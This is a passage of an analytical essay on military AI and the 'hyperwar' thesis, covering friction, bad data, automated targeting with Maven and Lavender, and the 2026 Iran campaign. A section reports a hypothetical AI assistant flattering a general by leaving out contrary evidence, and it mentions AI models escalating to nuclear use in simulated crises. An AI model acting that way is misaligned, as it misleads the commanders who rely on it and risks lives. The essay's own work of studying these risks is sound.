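But a threat deters only if the enemy knows about it and believes it. Countries can't inspect each other's software, so automatic retaliation, like restraint, is hard to prove. Players in RAND's wargame tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, but when the allies put their missile defenses on automatic, China only watched. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a government that puts its own people at risk shows it cares about the outcome.

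### What the Pentagon believes about speed

Whether an army delegates decisions depends on what its officials believe they would gain or lose by it. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, sent the Pentagon's leaders a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins," and told them to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment."

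Hegseth's orders therefore called for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and for monthly reports on how quickly the main projects were deploying and operating their systems. He listed testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring, and set up a board that could waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks."

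The memo is strong evidence that the Pentagon's leadership thinks it is in a race and considers delay worse than error, but weaker evidence that the Pentagon expects hyperwar. Most of the speed Hegseth demanded is in buying, updating and learning to use software, not in deciding to fire. One project would develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution," but the memo describes their job as battle management and decision support. It does not require commanders to give up human approval, so they could follow it fully and still have an officer approve every strike.

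But skipping tests would make accidents more likely, which would lower the real score for delegating. Officials might not notice this during what Horowitz calls a "hype period", when people overrate a new technology and stop looking for its errors. Two governments in such a period could both delegate because they believed the scores in the first game, even though accidents had already made mutual restraint the better choice.

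Harvard's Belfer Center expects American leaders to be more cautious if China blockades Taiwan. It thinks senior policymakers would probably limit the use of autonomous weapons, because they would worry about escalation and could not see how the AI reached its decisions. A blockade can last for weeks, which leaves time for a person to approve most shots, and one mistaken shot could turn the blockade into a war.

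## Friction and bad data in machine-speed combat

The timings so far hold only if the drone flies, the coordinates are right and the order gets through. In war, one of these fails nearly every day. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, called this friction. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote in *On War*.

Clausewitz described a traveler who expects to cover two more stages of a journey before night. The next post station has no fresh horses, the road gets worse, the country turns hilly, and the traveler is glad to find a poor bed long after dark. Each mishap is minor, but an army suffers thousands at once. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* quotes Clausewitz's observation that "countless minor incidents" combine to leave an army far short of its goal.

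*Fifty Shades of Friction* (Clodfelter, 2016), a study of American B-52 crews in the Vietnam War, quotes Clausewitz's list of what makes up the climate of war: danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance. All four can affect the howitzer battery facing a suspected launcher in the tree line. A loader under fire may set the wrong fuze. An officer may swap two digits of a grid reference after three nights without sleep. The drone video may not show whether the truck is a launcher or a decoy, and fog may drift across the trees just as the crew starts to look. Software could prevent errors caused by fear and tiredness, but fog could still hide the truck.

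### The promise to lift the fog

American forces have tried to see through the confusion of war with sensors and computers since at least the Vietnam War, when they placed sensors in the jungles of Laos to detect North Vietnamese supplies. The North Vietnamese fooled the sensors easily, and *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, judges the expensive project mildly successful at best.

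Hopes for a near-complete picture of the battlefield rose again in the 1990s. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) describes a proposal by Admiral William Owens, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces. Owens wanted to link existing sensors and weapons so that commanders could find, track and classify most or all important military objects in a box 200 nautical miles on a side. A Washington policy center had predicted in 1993 that new technology would give one side a picture of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy" and deny the other side such a picture.

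American weapons became much more precise between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde report that guided munitions rose from 8 percent of those the United States used in the first war to 68 percent in the second. But the precision strikes meant to kill Iraq's senior leaders in 2003 failed, and they killed more than 100 civilians. A bomb can hit its coordinates exactly and still miss a leader who has left the building. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde compare such a strike to a Swiss watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is set three hours slow.

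They complain more broadly that armies now fight "a one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy," which includes what sensors can measure but not why the enemy fights. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States and its allies sent teams to learn about local culture. Headquarters struggled to fit the teams' findings into the usual process and went back to remote surveillance and targeting.

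This is good evidence that targeting data can't win a war alone, but weaker evidence against the tactical part of the hyperwar thesis. Better sensors would probably not have given Afghanistan a government that could hold off the Taliban. But a destroyer crew doesn't need to understand the attacker's motives when it has 12 seconds to stop a missile.

*1+1 ≠ 2*, an essay in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, uses the term "digital friction" for the strain on forces that rely too heavily on networks in a war that remains unpredictable. It describes information overload as the new fog of war. Using more AI to sort the information is the obvious remedy, but it makes the army depend even more on its network. Not all the essay's examples fit the idea. In one, German soldiers in a NATO exercise mounted broomsticks on armored vehicles because they were short of guns, a shortage that networks did not cause.

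### Machines that do not tire

Watts, a retired US Air Force officer who had helped write the official survey of air power in the Gulf War, did not expect technology to end friction. If it reduced friction in some areas, he wrote, friction would "simply balloon in others," often unpredictably. He traced friction to three basic sources: the limits of the human body and mind, the scattering of information across places and times, and nonlinearity, meaning that small differences can have large and unpredictable results.

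Machines would clearly help with human limits such as exhaustion. Watts cites a historian's observation that Confederate soldiers in the American Civil War could stand almost anything for four days but usually cracked on the fifth. Something similar happened on the last night of the four-day ground war against Iraq in 1991, when the exhausted commanders of the US VII Corps failed to take a road junction that their superior, General Norman Schwarzkopf, wanted. The corps stopped six and a half hours before the offensive officially ended. A British general, Rupert Smith, had begun issuing written orders because tired people misunderstand spoken ones. With enough power and spare parts, software could work as well on the fifth day as on the first.

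Watts thought that people's presence alone would keep friction in war. Supporters of hyperwar can agree and argue that an army should therefore remove people from combat, but that army would still face the other two sources of friction.

In 1991, three researchers at RAND built a simple computer model of a battle. Two sides wore each other down according to fixed equations, called for reinforcements when their losses or the ratio of forces reached a set level, and withdrew at another level. Starting with more troops did not always help a side win. Against 500 Blue troops, Red won when it started with 884 troops but lost when it started with 1,623, and the winner changed many times between those two starting numbers.

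The erratic results in this simulated battle came from the rule that called in reinforcements according to how the battle was going, and they mostly disappeared when the researchers set the reinforcements in advance. Two automated armies would run on thousands of such rules. The researchers warned against assuming that real battles behave like their model, but the model included no fatigue or fear, so it does show that combat can be unpredictable without human weakness.

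The weak part of Watts's argument is his claim that friction removed in one place grows elsewhere. He concedes that no general measure of friction exists, so nobody can check whether technology adds as much friction as it removes. An army that halved its errors from exhaustion and gained a few software faults would be better off. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, makes the safer claim that new technologies appear to reduce some kinds of friction and amplify others, and may add new ones.

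### How bad data reaches the guns

Software relies entirely on data, so most of the uncertainty that machines face is data friction, the delay and error that arise in collecting, moving, cleaning, updating and interpreting data. If software ran most of the howitzer battery's kill chain, these problems could occur at several points between the tree line and the guns.

Friction may start with a gap in what the sensors can see. If trees hide a truck, a weapons battery can wait for a better view, which causes delay, or treat the place as empty, which risks an error. At the end of the Gulf War, American intelligence had eight Iraqi nuclear sites on its target list and believed that bombing had destroyed or damaged seven of them. International inspectors eventually found 39 nuclear facilities at 19 locations. Faster software working from the same list would have got through the eight targets sooner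 but still missed the other facilities.

Next, the report has to pass between systems that may store the same fact in different formats. If the artillery program rejects the drone unit's file, somebody has to retype it, and the battery loses a few minutes. A worse case is that the program accepts the file but misreads it. A latitude of 33 degrees 30 minutes equals 33.5 degrees, but a program that reads it as 33.30 will aim about 22 kilometers off target. Such mistakes have many chances to occur in NATO, which has to combine the equipment of 32 national forces, some of it decades old. AI may reduce this kind of data friction the most, since language models are good at converting between formats.

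Outdated records cause errors without slowing an operation down, because an outdated entry looks the same as a current one. If 2 percent of the buildings on a list change use each year and nobody updates it, about 9.6 percent of the entries will be wrong after five years. Software that picked 200 targets from that list would pick about 19 buildings whose use had changed. Outdated records are one suspected cause of the strike on a school in Minab during the 2026 war with Iran. In fast operations, a record can go out of date within hours. On the last night of the 1991 offensive, senior headquarters no longer knew exactly where some of their own units were.

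If the enemy jams the radio link, as both armies do in Ukraine, the army has to choose between delay and the risk of error. A drone that circles until it hears from its operator may lose the target. A drone that carries on with its last order may strike a farmhouse after the operator has learned that a family is inside. This kind of friction strengthens the case for delegation, because a weapon that can finish its task alone doesn't need the link. Jamming could push armies toward autonomy even when they have plenty of time for a human decision.

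Conditions can also change after the software is trained. A program trained to recognize trucks in summer fields may do badly in snow, and it will often give a wrong answer as quickly as a right one. The computer scientist David Parnas raised a similar problem in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. He argued that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys without anyone knowing beforehand what either would look like, and that nobody could test it under realistic conditions.

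Parnas also explained that ordinary military software works as well as it does because programmers fix it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter to do so. He expected a nuclear missile war to last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs. Any war fast enough to be called hyperwar would have the same problem.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay has argued, with Avi Goldfarb, that AI makes human judgment more important in war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay updates Parnas's criticism. Machine learning works best when examples are plentiful, feedback is clear and the task doesn't change quickly. War rarely offers any of these, and if AI speeds it up, conditions will change even faster. Lindsay accepts that AI can be useful for well-defined military problems, especially in logistics, administration and intelligence.

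Finally, the enemy may corrupt the data on purpose. Watts predicted that armies with digital networks would be more vulnerable to subtle deception. Suppose the enemy hides ten launchers among 90 decoys, and the battery's software recognizes nine of the launchers and rejects 80 percent of the decoys. It would send the guns 27 targets, 18 of them decoys, so two thirds of the strikes would hit decoys. Checking again with the same program wouldn't help much. Deception can also slow the battery down if its crew learns about the decoys and begins to doubt every real launcher.

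An error does more damage when a machine acts on it repeatedly. In 2018, a false sensor reading caused an automatic system on Lion Air flight 610 to keep pushing the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. The system worked as programmed, and after each correction by the pilots it could push the nose down again. The crash killed 189 people. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde cite it as a case of a system responding to faulty data.

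If a gun battery repeats an error, the number of bad strikes is roughly its rate of attack multiplied by the time it takes someone to notice. A battery that attacks four targets an hour with misread coordinates will make 12 bad strikes if the staff need three hours to find the fault. With software that allowed 40 attacks an hour, it would make 120. An army that speeds up its strikes therefore needs to speed up its assessment too, which still depends on getting a good look at what the shells hit. But once engineers find a fault in software, they can correct every copy, while an army has to retrain its people one at a time.

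### Guessing what the enemy is up to

Some critics would not trust AI to command even with perfect data. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, base their objection on the distinction between induction and abduction. Induction goes from many past cases to a general pattern. For example, if most vehicles of this shape were launchers, this one probably is too. Abduction goes from a puzzling fact to its best explanation. If a launcher has stood in full view for an hour with a cold engine, the best explanation may be that the enemy wants the battery to fire at it.

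Hunter and Bowen argue that command in war requires abduction, and that the induction used in machine learning cannot replace it. They conclude that AI will be of limited use in both tactical and strategic command, however much data or computing power it has.

They are right that soldiers need abduction. The CIA's *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025) calls it the most common kind of inference in intelligence work. But calling machine learning inductive describes how a program learns, which doesn't settle what it can do afterward. Children also learn from examples, and they later come up with explanations that nobody taught them. Testing a program on puzzling cases is the way to find out whether it can do the same.

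The systems have also changed a great deal. In a note to *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen explain that they mean "narrow" AI, built for limited tasks, and that they regard general AI as science fiction. They submitted the article on November 3, 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parnas was criticizing programs that followed hand-written rules. The general-purpose models of 2026 can suggest several explanations for an odd observation, and they solve previously unsolved research problems, so it is no longer plausible that they can only match new cases to old ones.

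This is a strong reply to the claim that AI can never do what a commander does, but it doesn't show that AI would be a reliable commander. A mathematical problem doesn't change while a model works on it, and the model can often check its answer, whereas an enemy changes the problem on purpose. No amount of reasoning can recover a fact that is missing from the available data, so the battery may not learn whether the truck was real until after the shells land, if at all.

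A model good at abductive reasoning would also identify the possibility of a decoy and request a thermal image of the engine, as a good officer would. The drone might need two minutes to get into position to take it. So better reasoning would reduce the battery's mistakes but might slow the strike.

### Software that agrees with the general

In June 2026 China's *PLA Daily* warned of a different problem, AI that flatters its users. The newspaper called it a "severe threat," Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, and blamed how developers train AI models, including their use of human feedback. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

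The newspaper expected this to trap commanders in "information cocoons." Suppose a general is convinced that the enemy will attack from the north and asks an AI assistant for the evidence. The assistant lists five signs of a northern attack but leaves out the bridging equipment that a drone has seen in the east. The staff copy the list into the evening report, and another program uses the report to write the next day's forecast. The list, the report and the forecast now agree, but all three are based on the general's original hunch.

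People flattered generals long before AI did, and Liu reports no operation that AI flattery has spoiled. But a human staff may include one stubborn intelligence officer who keeps raising a point the commander doesn't want to hear. If every headquarters used the same model, all of them could get the same agreeable answer within seconds.

Commanders can protect themselves fairly easily by asking the question without giving their own opinion, and by having a second program write the case that the attack will come from somewhere else. The program would write this in seconds, but the general would need several minutes to read and consider it. A headquarters trying to act at machine speed would be tempted to skip that review.

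### Less friction than the enemy

Supporters of the hyperwar thesis could accept nearly all these criticisms and still expect the faster side to win, because a force only has to suffer less friction than its enemy. Watts himself argues that the difference in friction between the two sides matters most, and calls the question of whether technology can reduce one side's friction to near zero "a false issue."

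His evidence from air combat supports them. Analysts reconstructed 112 air battles of the Vietnam War, fought between December 1971 and January 1973, in which at least one aircraft went down. They found that 81 percent of the crews shot down, on both sides, had either not noticed the attack or noticed it too late to defend themselves. More than a fifth of the crews shot down saw the attacker just before they were hit but had no time to respond effectively. A few more seconds would have helped these crews more than better information about the battle.

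Whether this applies to the ground war depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose a fast force attacks 12 targets an hour, 70 percent of them real, while a slow force attacks two an hour, 90 percent of them real. After 100 minutes, the fast force has hit 14 real targets and the slow force three. If those 14 include most of the slow force's guns, the slow force's greater accuracy comes too late to help it.

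Now suppose the slow force survives and each side has only enough shells for 20 attacks. The slow force will finish with 18 hits and two mistakes, and the fast force with 14 hits and six mistakes. If those six attacks hit plywood decoys, the fast force has wasted some shells, but if one hits a neutral country's ship, it may make an enemy of that country. Speed is therefore most likely to make up for errors in a short fight with plenty of ammunition and few bystanders.

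The slow force can also make the fast one less accurate. If it put out enough decoys to cut the fast force's accuracy from 70 percent to 30, the same 20 attacks would hit only six real targets. The fast force could retrain its software to recognize the decoys, but first it would have to find out that it had been shelling them, and at 12 attacks an hour it would run out of shells in less than two hours.

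## When a slower decision is worth more

The slow force in those examples wasted fewer shells because it took longer over each target. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be, and nobody can judge that from a drone video. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, draw on economics to build a theory of military AI around this problem. They think AI makes human judgment more important and could make wars longer and less decisive.

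### Cheaper prediction, more valuable judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from what is available, so recognizing a launcher in a blurred image counts as prediction even though the launcher is already there. Judgment means deciding how much each possible result matters. Software might estimate an 80 percent chance that the truck in the tree line is a launcher, but someone still has to decide how bad it would be to hit a farmer's truck and how much good it would do to destroy a launcher this afternoon.

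The argument depends on the economic distinction between substitutes and complements. A substitute replaces something else, so cheap tractors put horses out of work. People use a complement alongside something else, so cheap bread sells more butter. Machine prediction substitutes for the analyst who used to watch the drone video, but it complements the officer who decides what to do about what the video shows. The officer's work grows because an army that finds ten times as many trucks has ten times as many decisions to make about them.

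In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Syria. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. The software detected the vehicle correctly, but because it did, the commander had to decide in the middle of a raid what the three men were doing there.

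Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how easily someone can define the goal:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal easy to define** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Goal hard to define** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

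A destroyer's missile defense probably belongs in the top left box too, because the goal is simple and the ship's own radar supplies most of the data. A strike on a suspected launcher near a farmhouse could fall into any of the other three boxes.

When a commander can specify in advance exactly when to fire, one judgment covers thousands of cases and command becomes more centralized. Otherwise, every prediction needs a new judgment, often from someone junior. Goldfarb and Lindsay recall the Marine general Charles Krulak's "strategic corporal," whose small decisions can have large political results. They think this corporal will now also need to be a talented hacker who can reprogram systems when unforeseen problems arise.

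They find a precedent in earlier automation. Machines first took over much of the moving and shooting, then much of the observing, and each time the human work moved to another part of the decision cycle. Guided weapons, for example, let armies use smaller forces but required more complex command. The XVIII Airborne Corps fits this pattern poorly, since 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had once needed 2,000. Some of that work may have moved to software companies and data centers, but this seems unlikely to account for all 1,980 people.

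The theory forecasts slower wars partly because an enemy who can't hide from the software has an incentive to change the problem, for example by feeding the software false data, spreading disinformation or presenting it with targets that are morally harder to attack. More people on the AI-enabled side also have a say in each decision, which can lead to second-guessing and paralysis. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022), a longer article, again predicts uncertainty, friction within organizations and constant controversy. A war could still drag on for years even if it consisted of thousands of fights that each lasted a few seconds, so the theory is a better argument against machines running campaigns than against machines shooting down missiles.

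Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) reached a more qualified conclusion in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*. In their model, prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult. In complex environments, the effect of better prediction on judgment depends heavily on whether it lets a machine make the whole decision, as supporters of the hyperwar thesis expect it will.

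### Software that ranks the targets

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that nearly every impressive achievement in AI was an advance in prediction. This is still true in a narrow sense, since a language model predicts the next word. But those words can now form a list of targets ranked by importance, with reasons, and Goldfarb and Lindsay define deciding what is important as judgment.

Armies already use AI for such work. In March 2026, Lindsay noted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* that the US military had used Anthropic's Claude with Maven to help planners decide on targets and priorities. Three months later, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds but leaves people to select the targets, according to *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026).

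Lindsay did not think this changed the conclusion. He wrote in the Georgia Tech commentary that people have preferences and commitments about what happens in the world and AI systems "intrinsically do not," so people still make the judgments that matter.

This defends less than the original theory claimed. "Judgment" covers both setting a goal and working out what the goal requires in a particular case. An accountant with no stake in a client's retirement can still be very good at working out what the client's wishes imply. If AI becomes equally good at applying a commander's wishes, the commander's values will matter as much as ever, but they won't slow anything down, because the commander can state them before the war. James Lacey proposes this in Small Wars Journal, but the software would have to apply those wishes sensibly to events that nobody foresaw. When Kenneth Payne ran simulated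 crises with AI models, nearly all of them turned nuclear. That is a reason to doubt the software could do this, though Payne gave the models far less guidance than Lacey has in mind.

Lindsay was already treating the question as open in 2022, when Georgia Tech quoted him asking when people would automate judgment, or whether some parts of it "cannot be automated." The strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith takes up the question in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Smith follows the same economic logic, in which judgment becomes more important as machine intelligence becomes abundant. But Smith defines strategy without assuming that a human must do the reasoning, and asks whether strategic judgment can remain exclusively human. A planned second essay will address authority and responsibility if machines do learn to exercise such judgment.

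The theory's claims about data have aged better than its claims about judgment. Richards and Arrington point out that in the Air Force test where the best tool's plans were 97 percent workable, the company behind the tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written material before the software was given the problem. On a battlefield, somebody would have to do that work during the fighting, or the software would have to do it alone with whatever data came in.

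### What waiting is worth

Suppose an artillery battery can shell only one of two vehicles parked under trees. One is a rocket launcher, and the other carries civilians fleeing the fighting. If the battery fires now, it has an 80 percent chance of picking the launcher. If it waits for a better image, there is a 30 percent chance that both vehicles will have gone, but if they are still there, its chance of picking the launcher rises to 95 percent. These figures are invented.

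Call the gain from a right strike G and the loss from a wrong one L, and count an escape as zero. The average results are:

strike now = 0.80G − 0.20L

wait = 0.70 × (0.95G − 0.05L) = 0.665G − 0.035L

Waiting is better when 0.165L > 0.135G, or when L is more than about 0.82G. So if hitting the civilians would be at least as bad as hitting the launcher would be good, the battery should wait, even though it will lose the launcher almost a third of the time.

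The answer is sensitive to how easily the target can escape. With the other figures unchanged:

| Chance of losing the target by waiting | Waiting is better when |
|---|---|
| 15% | always |
| 30% | L is more than 0.82G |
| 50% | L is more than 1.9G |
| 80% | L is more than 3.2G |

At 15 percent, waiting is preferable even if a wrong strike carries no penalty, because the better image adds more hits on the launcher than escapes prevent.

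Fixed targets are therefore the clearest case for waiting. A bridge or a headquarters will usually be there tomorrow, so there is little harm in checking it again. According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, nobody took the time to check the latest satellite images before the strike on the school in Minab. Waiting also makes sense when the target is a suspected commander who sleeps in the same apartment every night, or an unidentified ship approaching a blockade line at a few knots. The same is true of almost any shot that might start a war, because L could be enormous.

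Speed is worth more against a tank column crossing an empty plain, where nearly everything in view is hostile, or against a gun that will move as soon as it has fired. An incoming missile is the extreme case, since the ship has only seconds to stop it and G includes the lives of the crew. Even there L may not be small, because a short deadline doesn't reduce the harm a mistake does. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser with the advanced Aegis defense system, hurrying to meet such a deadline, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake.

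Supporters of faster strikes can fairly reply that delay kills people too, since the launcher may be about to fire on a town. G therefore has to include whatever harm a successful strike would prevent. Suppose the launcher will kill ten people if it survives, and the other vehicle carries four. Counting only those deaths, striking now kills 2.8 people on average and waiting kills about 3.5, so the battery should fire at once. If the other vehicle is a bus with 20 people aboard, striking now kills six on average and waiting kills about four, so the battery should wait.

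The enemy can also change these numbers. For example, it can raise L by parking launchers beside buses, without making the launchers any harder to recognize. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this kind of response. Better image recognition doesn't counter it, so the army can either accept more civilian deaths or slow down.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

If the accounts of Israel's use of Lavender are accurate, much of the hurry there was unnecessary. Besides the 20-second reviews, the sources said that early in the war officers had sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists and did not have to check the intelligence behind them. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes one source as saying that people often served as a "rubber stamp." The sources also said the army knew the system was right only about 90 percent of the time, Fortune (2024) reported.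 At that rate, a list of 10,000 names would include about 1,000 people who weren't militants, and a check that the target was male would not catch the error for any of the men among them.

Three considerations favor waiting. The sources described most of the people on the list as unimportant, which makes G small. The army struck many of them at home with their families, which makes L large. A man who goes home tonight will probably go home again next week, so the chance of losing him by waiting a day is fairly low.

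The Israeli military (IDF) gives a different account. Its procedures require a trained intelligence analyst to identify each target and an authorized officer to approve it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and that it called its information systems "merely tools for analysts." Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts of the short reviews.

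Both accounts could be partly true. A 20-second review can satisfy a rule about who must review a target as easily as a 20-minute review can. The IDF could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long its reviews took and how many targets its analysts rejected.

Even if the reviews were that short, AI may not have been the main reason. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests a mixture of pressure to produce targets, tired analysts and automation bias (giving a machine's advice too much weight). Lindsay thinks lax Israeli rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias. An army that accepts many civilian deaths has set L low, so a quick review is reasonable by its own values, even with a better interface.

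### Do people defer to the machine?

Experiments show that people can defer heavily to AI, but the results for soldiers are mixed. In a 2020 study, *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants looked at scanning results and said which of several people was a terrorist. Essentially nobody chose person C. When the researchers told another group that an AI had identified C, 35 percent chose C. All of them, including one who wrote that "artificial intelligence does not lie," explained that they trusted the AI.

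Military training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy at West Point had a more accurate view of AI than the general public and were less susceptible to automation bias. In a field study of ethical decisions, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following it blindly. Those self-reports are limited evidence, since few people would describe themselves as following anything blindly.

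These results make it hard to claim that officers will inevitably approve whatever the software suggests. But a well-trained student in a study is in a much better position to disagree than a wartime officer who is on a third night without sleep and has 40 targets still in the queue. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which urges Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that automation bias is worst in the conditions that make autonomy most useful, such as time pressure and broken communications. This is plausible. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had to decide quickly and approved the software's mistake. One case doesn't establish how often this happens. Researchers could find out by giving tired soldiers wrong advice at several speeds.

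Orders can produce the same result even when soldiers are not biased. *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that if standard procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves, the senior officers who wrote those procedures are at fault.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Field evidence on whether AI targeting reduces harm to civilians is scarce. A November 2026 study by Shabibi for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven reportedly arrived at an airbase there. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so it could count the strikes and reported casualties in each period.

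Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that the number of strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79. Most of the additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the rise in deaths per strike for the other 19.

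Airwars also found reports of dead or injured civilians in about one strike in seven before Maven and more than one in five afterwards. The earlier figure is only about nine of 64 strikes, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The Trump administration had also changed the rules for strikes shortly before Maven arrived. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened this standard for part of Somalia and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and deaths, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

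The study therefore can't show that Maven killed anyone. Its stated conclusion is only that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, and the figures support that. A stronger study would compare Somalia with a country where the same rules changed but Maven was not introduced, or would compare individual strikes with and without the software. The second comparison would need records that only the Pentagon has.

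The change of rules is more relevant to the value of waiting than the software is. A crew that needs near certainty often has to keep watching and sometimes has to let the target go. When the administration dropped that requirement, it treated mistakes as less serious than before, or escapes as more serious. Faster software would then have helped crews act on a decision to wait less.

### Where the saved minutes go

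AI could also make waiting easier. In the tree line example, software would save enough time on airspace and no-strike checks for the drone to take a thermal image and expose a decoy, and the battery could still fire before the launcher left. In the example with two vehicles, if quicker checks cut the chance of an escape from 30 percent to 15, waiting would be the better choice regardless of how much harm a mistake would do.

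Richards and Arrington want headquarters to use AI to shrink the part of the staff that produces information, while largely keeping the part that coordinates it and is responsible for it. They also warn against cutting too many people, because a small staff may not cope when a network fails or a section chief dies during a crisis.

But an army can use the saved minutes to strike more targets instead. The reported jump in Israeli target production suggests that this happened in Gaza, and the strike figures from Somalia are at least consistent with it. A commander's superiors can count the strikes carried out but have no way to count those that a second look prevented.

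Better software also weakens the case for waiting. The first look at the two vehicles might be right 92 percent of the time instead of 80. If a second look still reached 95 percent and the launcher still had a 30 percent chance of escaping, the battery should then wait only if L were more than about 5.7 times G. But it would have to know that the 92 percent applied to this tree line, in this weather, against this enemy's decoys. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry that fewer commanders will be able to judge this. They argue that officers acquire what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a whole situation quickly, through practice, and that reliance on AI erodes it. If they are right, officers learn when to overrule the machine partly by doing the staff work that armies most want to automate.

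## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran, which the US military named Operation Epic Fury. American planners made unprecedented use of AI during the 38-day campaign, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Planning an air campaign is operational work, so the war is a better test than any simulation of whether commanders hand that work to machines and what they gain from the added speed. It can't show how evenly matched forces would fare, because the attackers were far stronger than Iran and would probably have controlled its airspace even if they had planned more slowly.

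### What Maven, Claude and people did

Maven began as a Pentagon team of about 45 people whose software searched hours of drone video for possible terrorist targets. Palantir later built the much broader Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on this system in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

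Suppose a planner is preparing a strike on a radar station. Maven shows the station with related images and reports, and a language model summarizes the documents. Maven can suggest the station as a target, help rank it against others, and recommend a weapon and the fuel needed. The planner then puts the strike together by clicking and dragging items on a screen. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that this turns hours or days of work into minutes. Planners probably save much of this time because they no longer have to look things up in one program and retype them in another.

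On its busiest day, the system processed about 20 billion tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write. Peak daily use had risen about 45-fold. Spread over 1,000 targets, 20 billion tokens would be 20 million each, or more than a hundred long books. Much of that text probably had nothing to do with strikes, but officers clearly relied on software to choose the small part they saw.

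Claude, Anthropic's language model, was used inside Maven, but accounts differ on how large its role was. Albergotti describes a modest one, scanning and summarizing documents. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan calls it an additional reasoning layer. The New York Times, as quoted by Futurism, cites sources who said it worked with Maven to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. These jobs overlap, because summarizing a 60-page file on a naval base requires judging which details matter. If the summary leaves out a clinic next door, the officer who reads it may never learn of it.

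Claude was one of at least two models in use. The Trump administration told a federal court that it had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, for strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

By every official account, people made the decisions to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, promised that they always would. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to take people out of the kill chain altogether. There is also no public evidence that software set the campaign's objectives or decided when it should end. The public record of the war therefore doesn't support the claim that delegation spreads to operational decisions, although an officer who sees only a ranked list and a summary has less to decide than Cooper's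 promise implies.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

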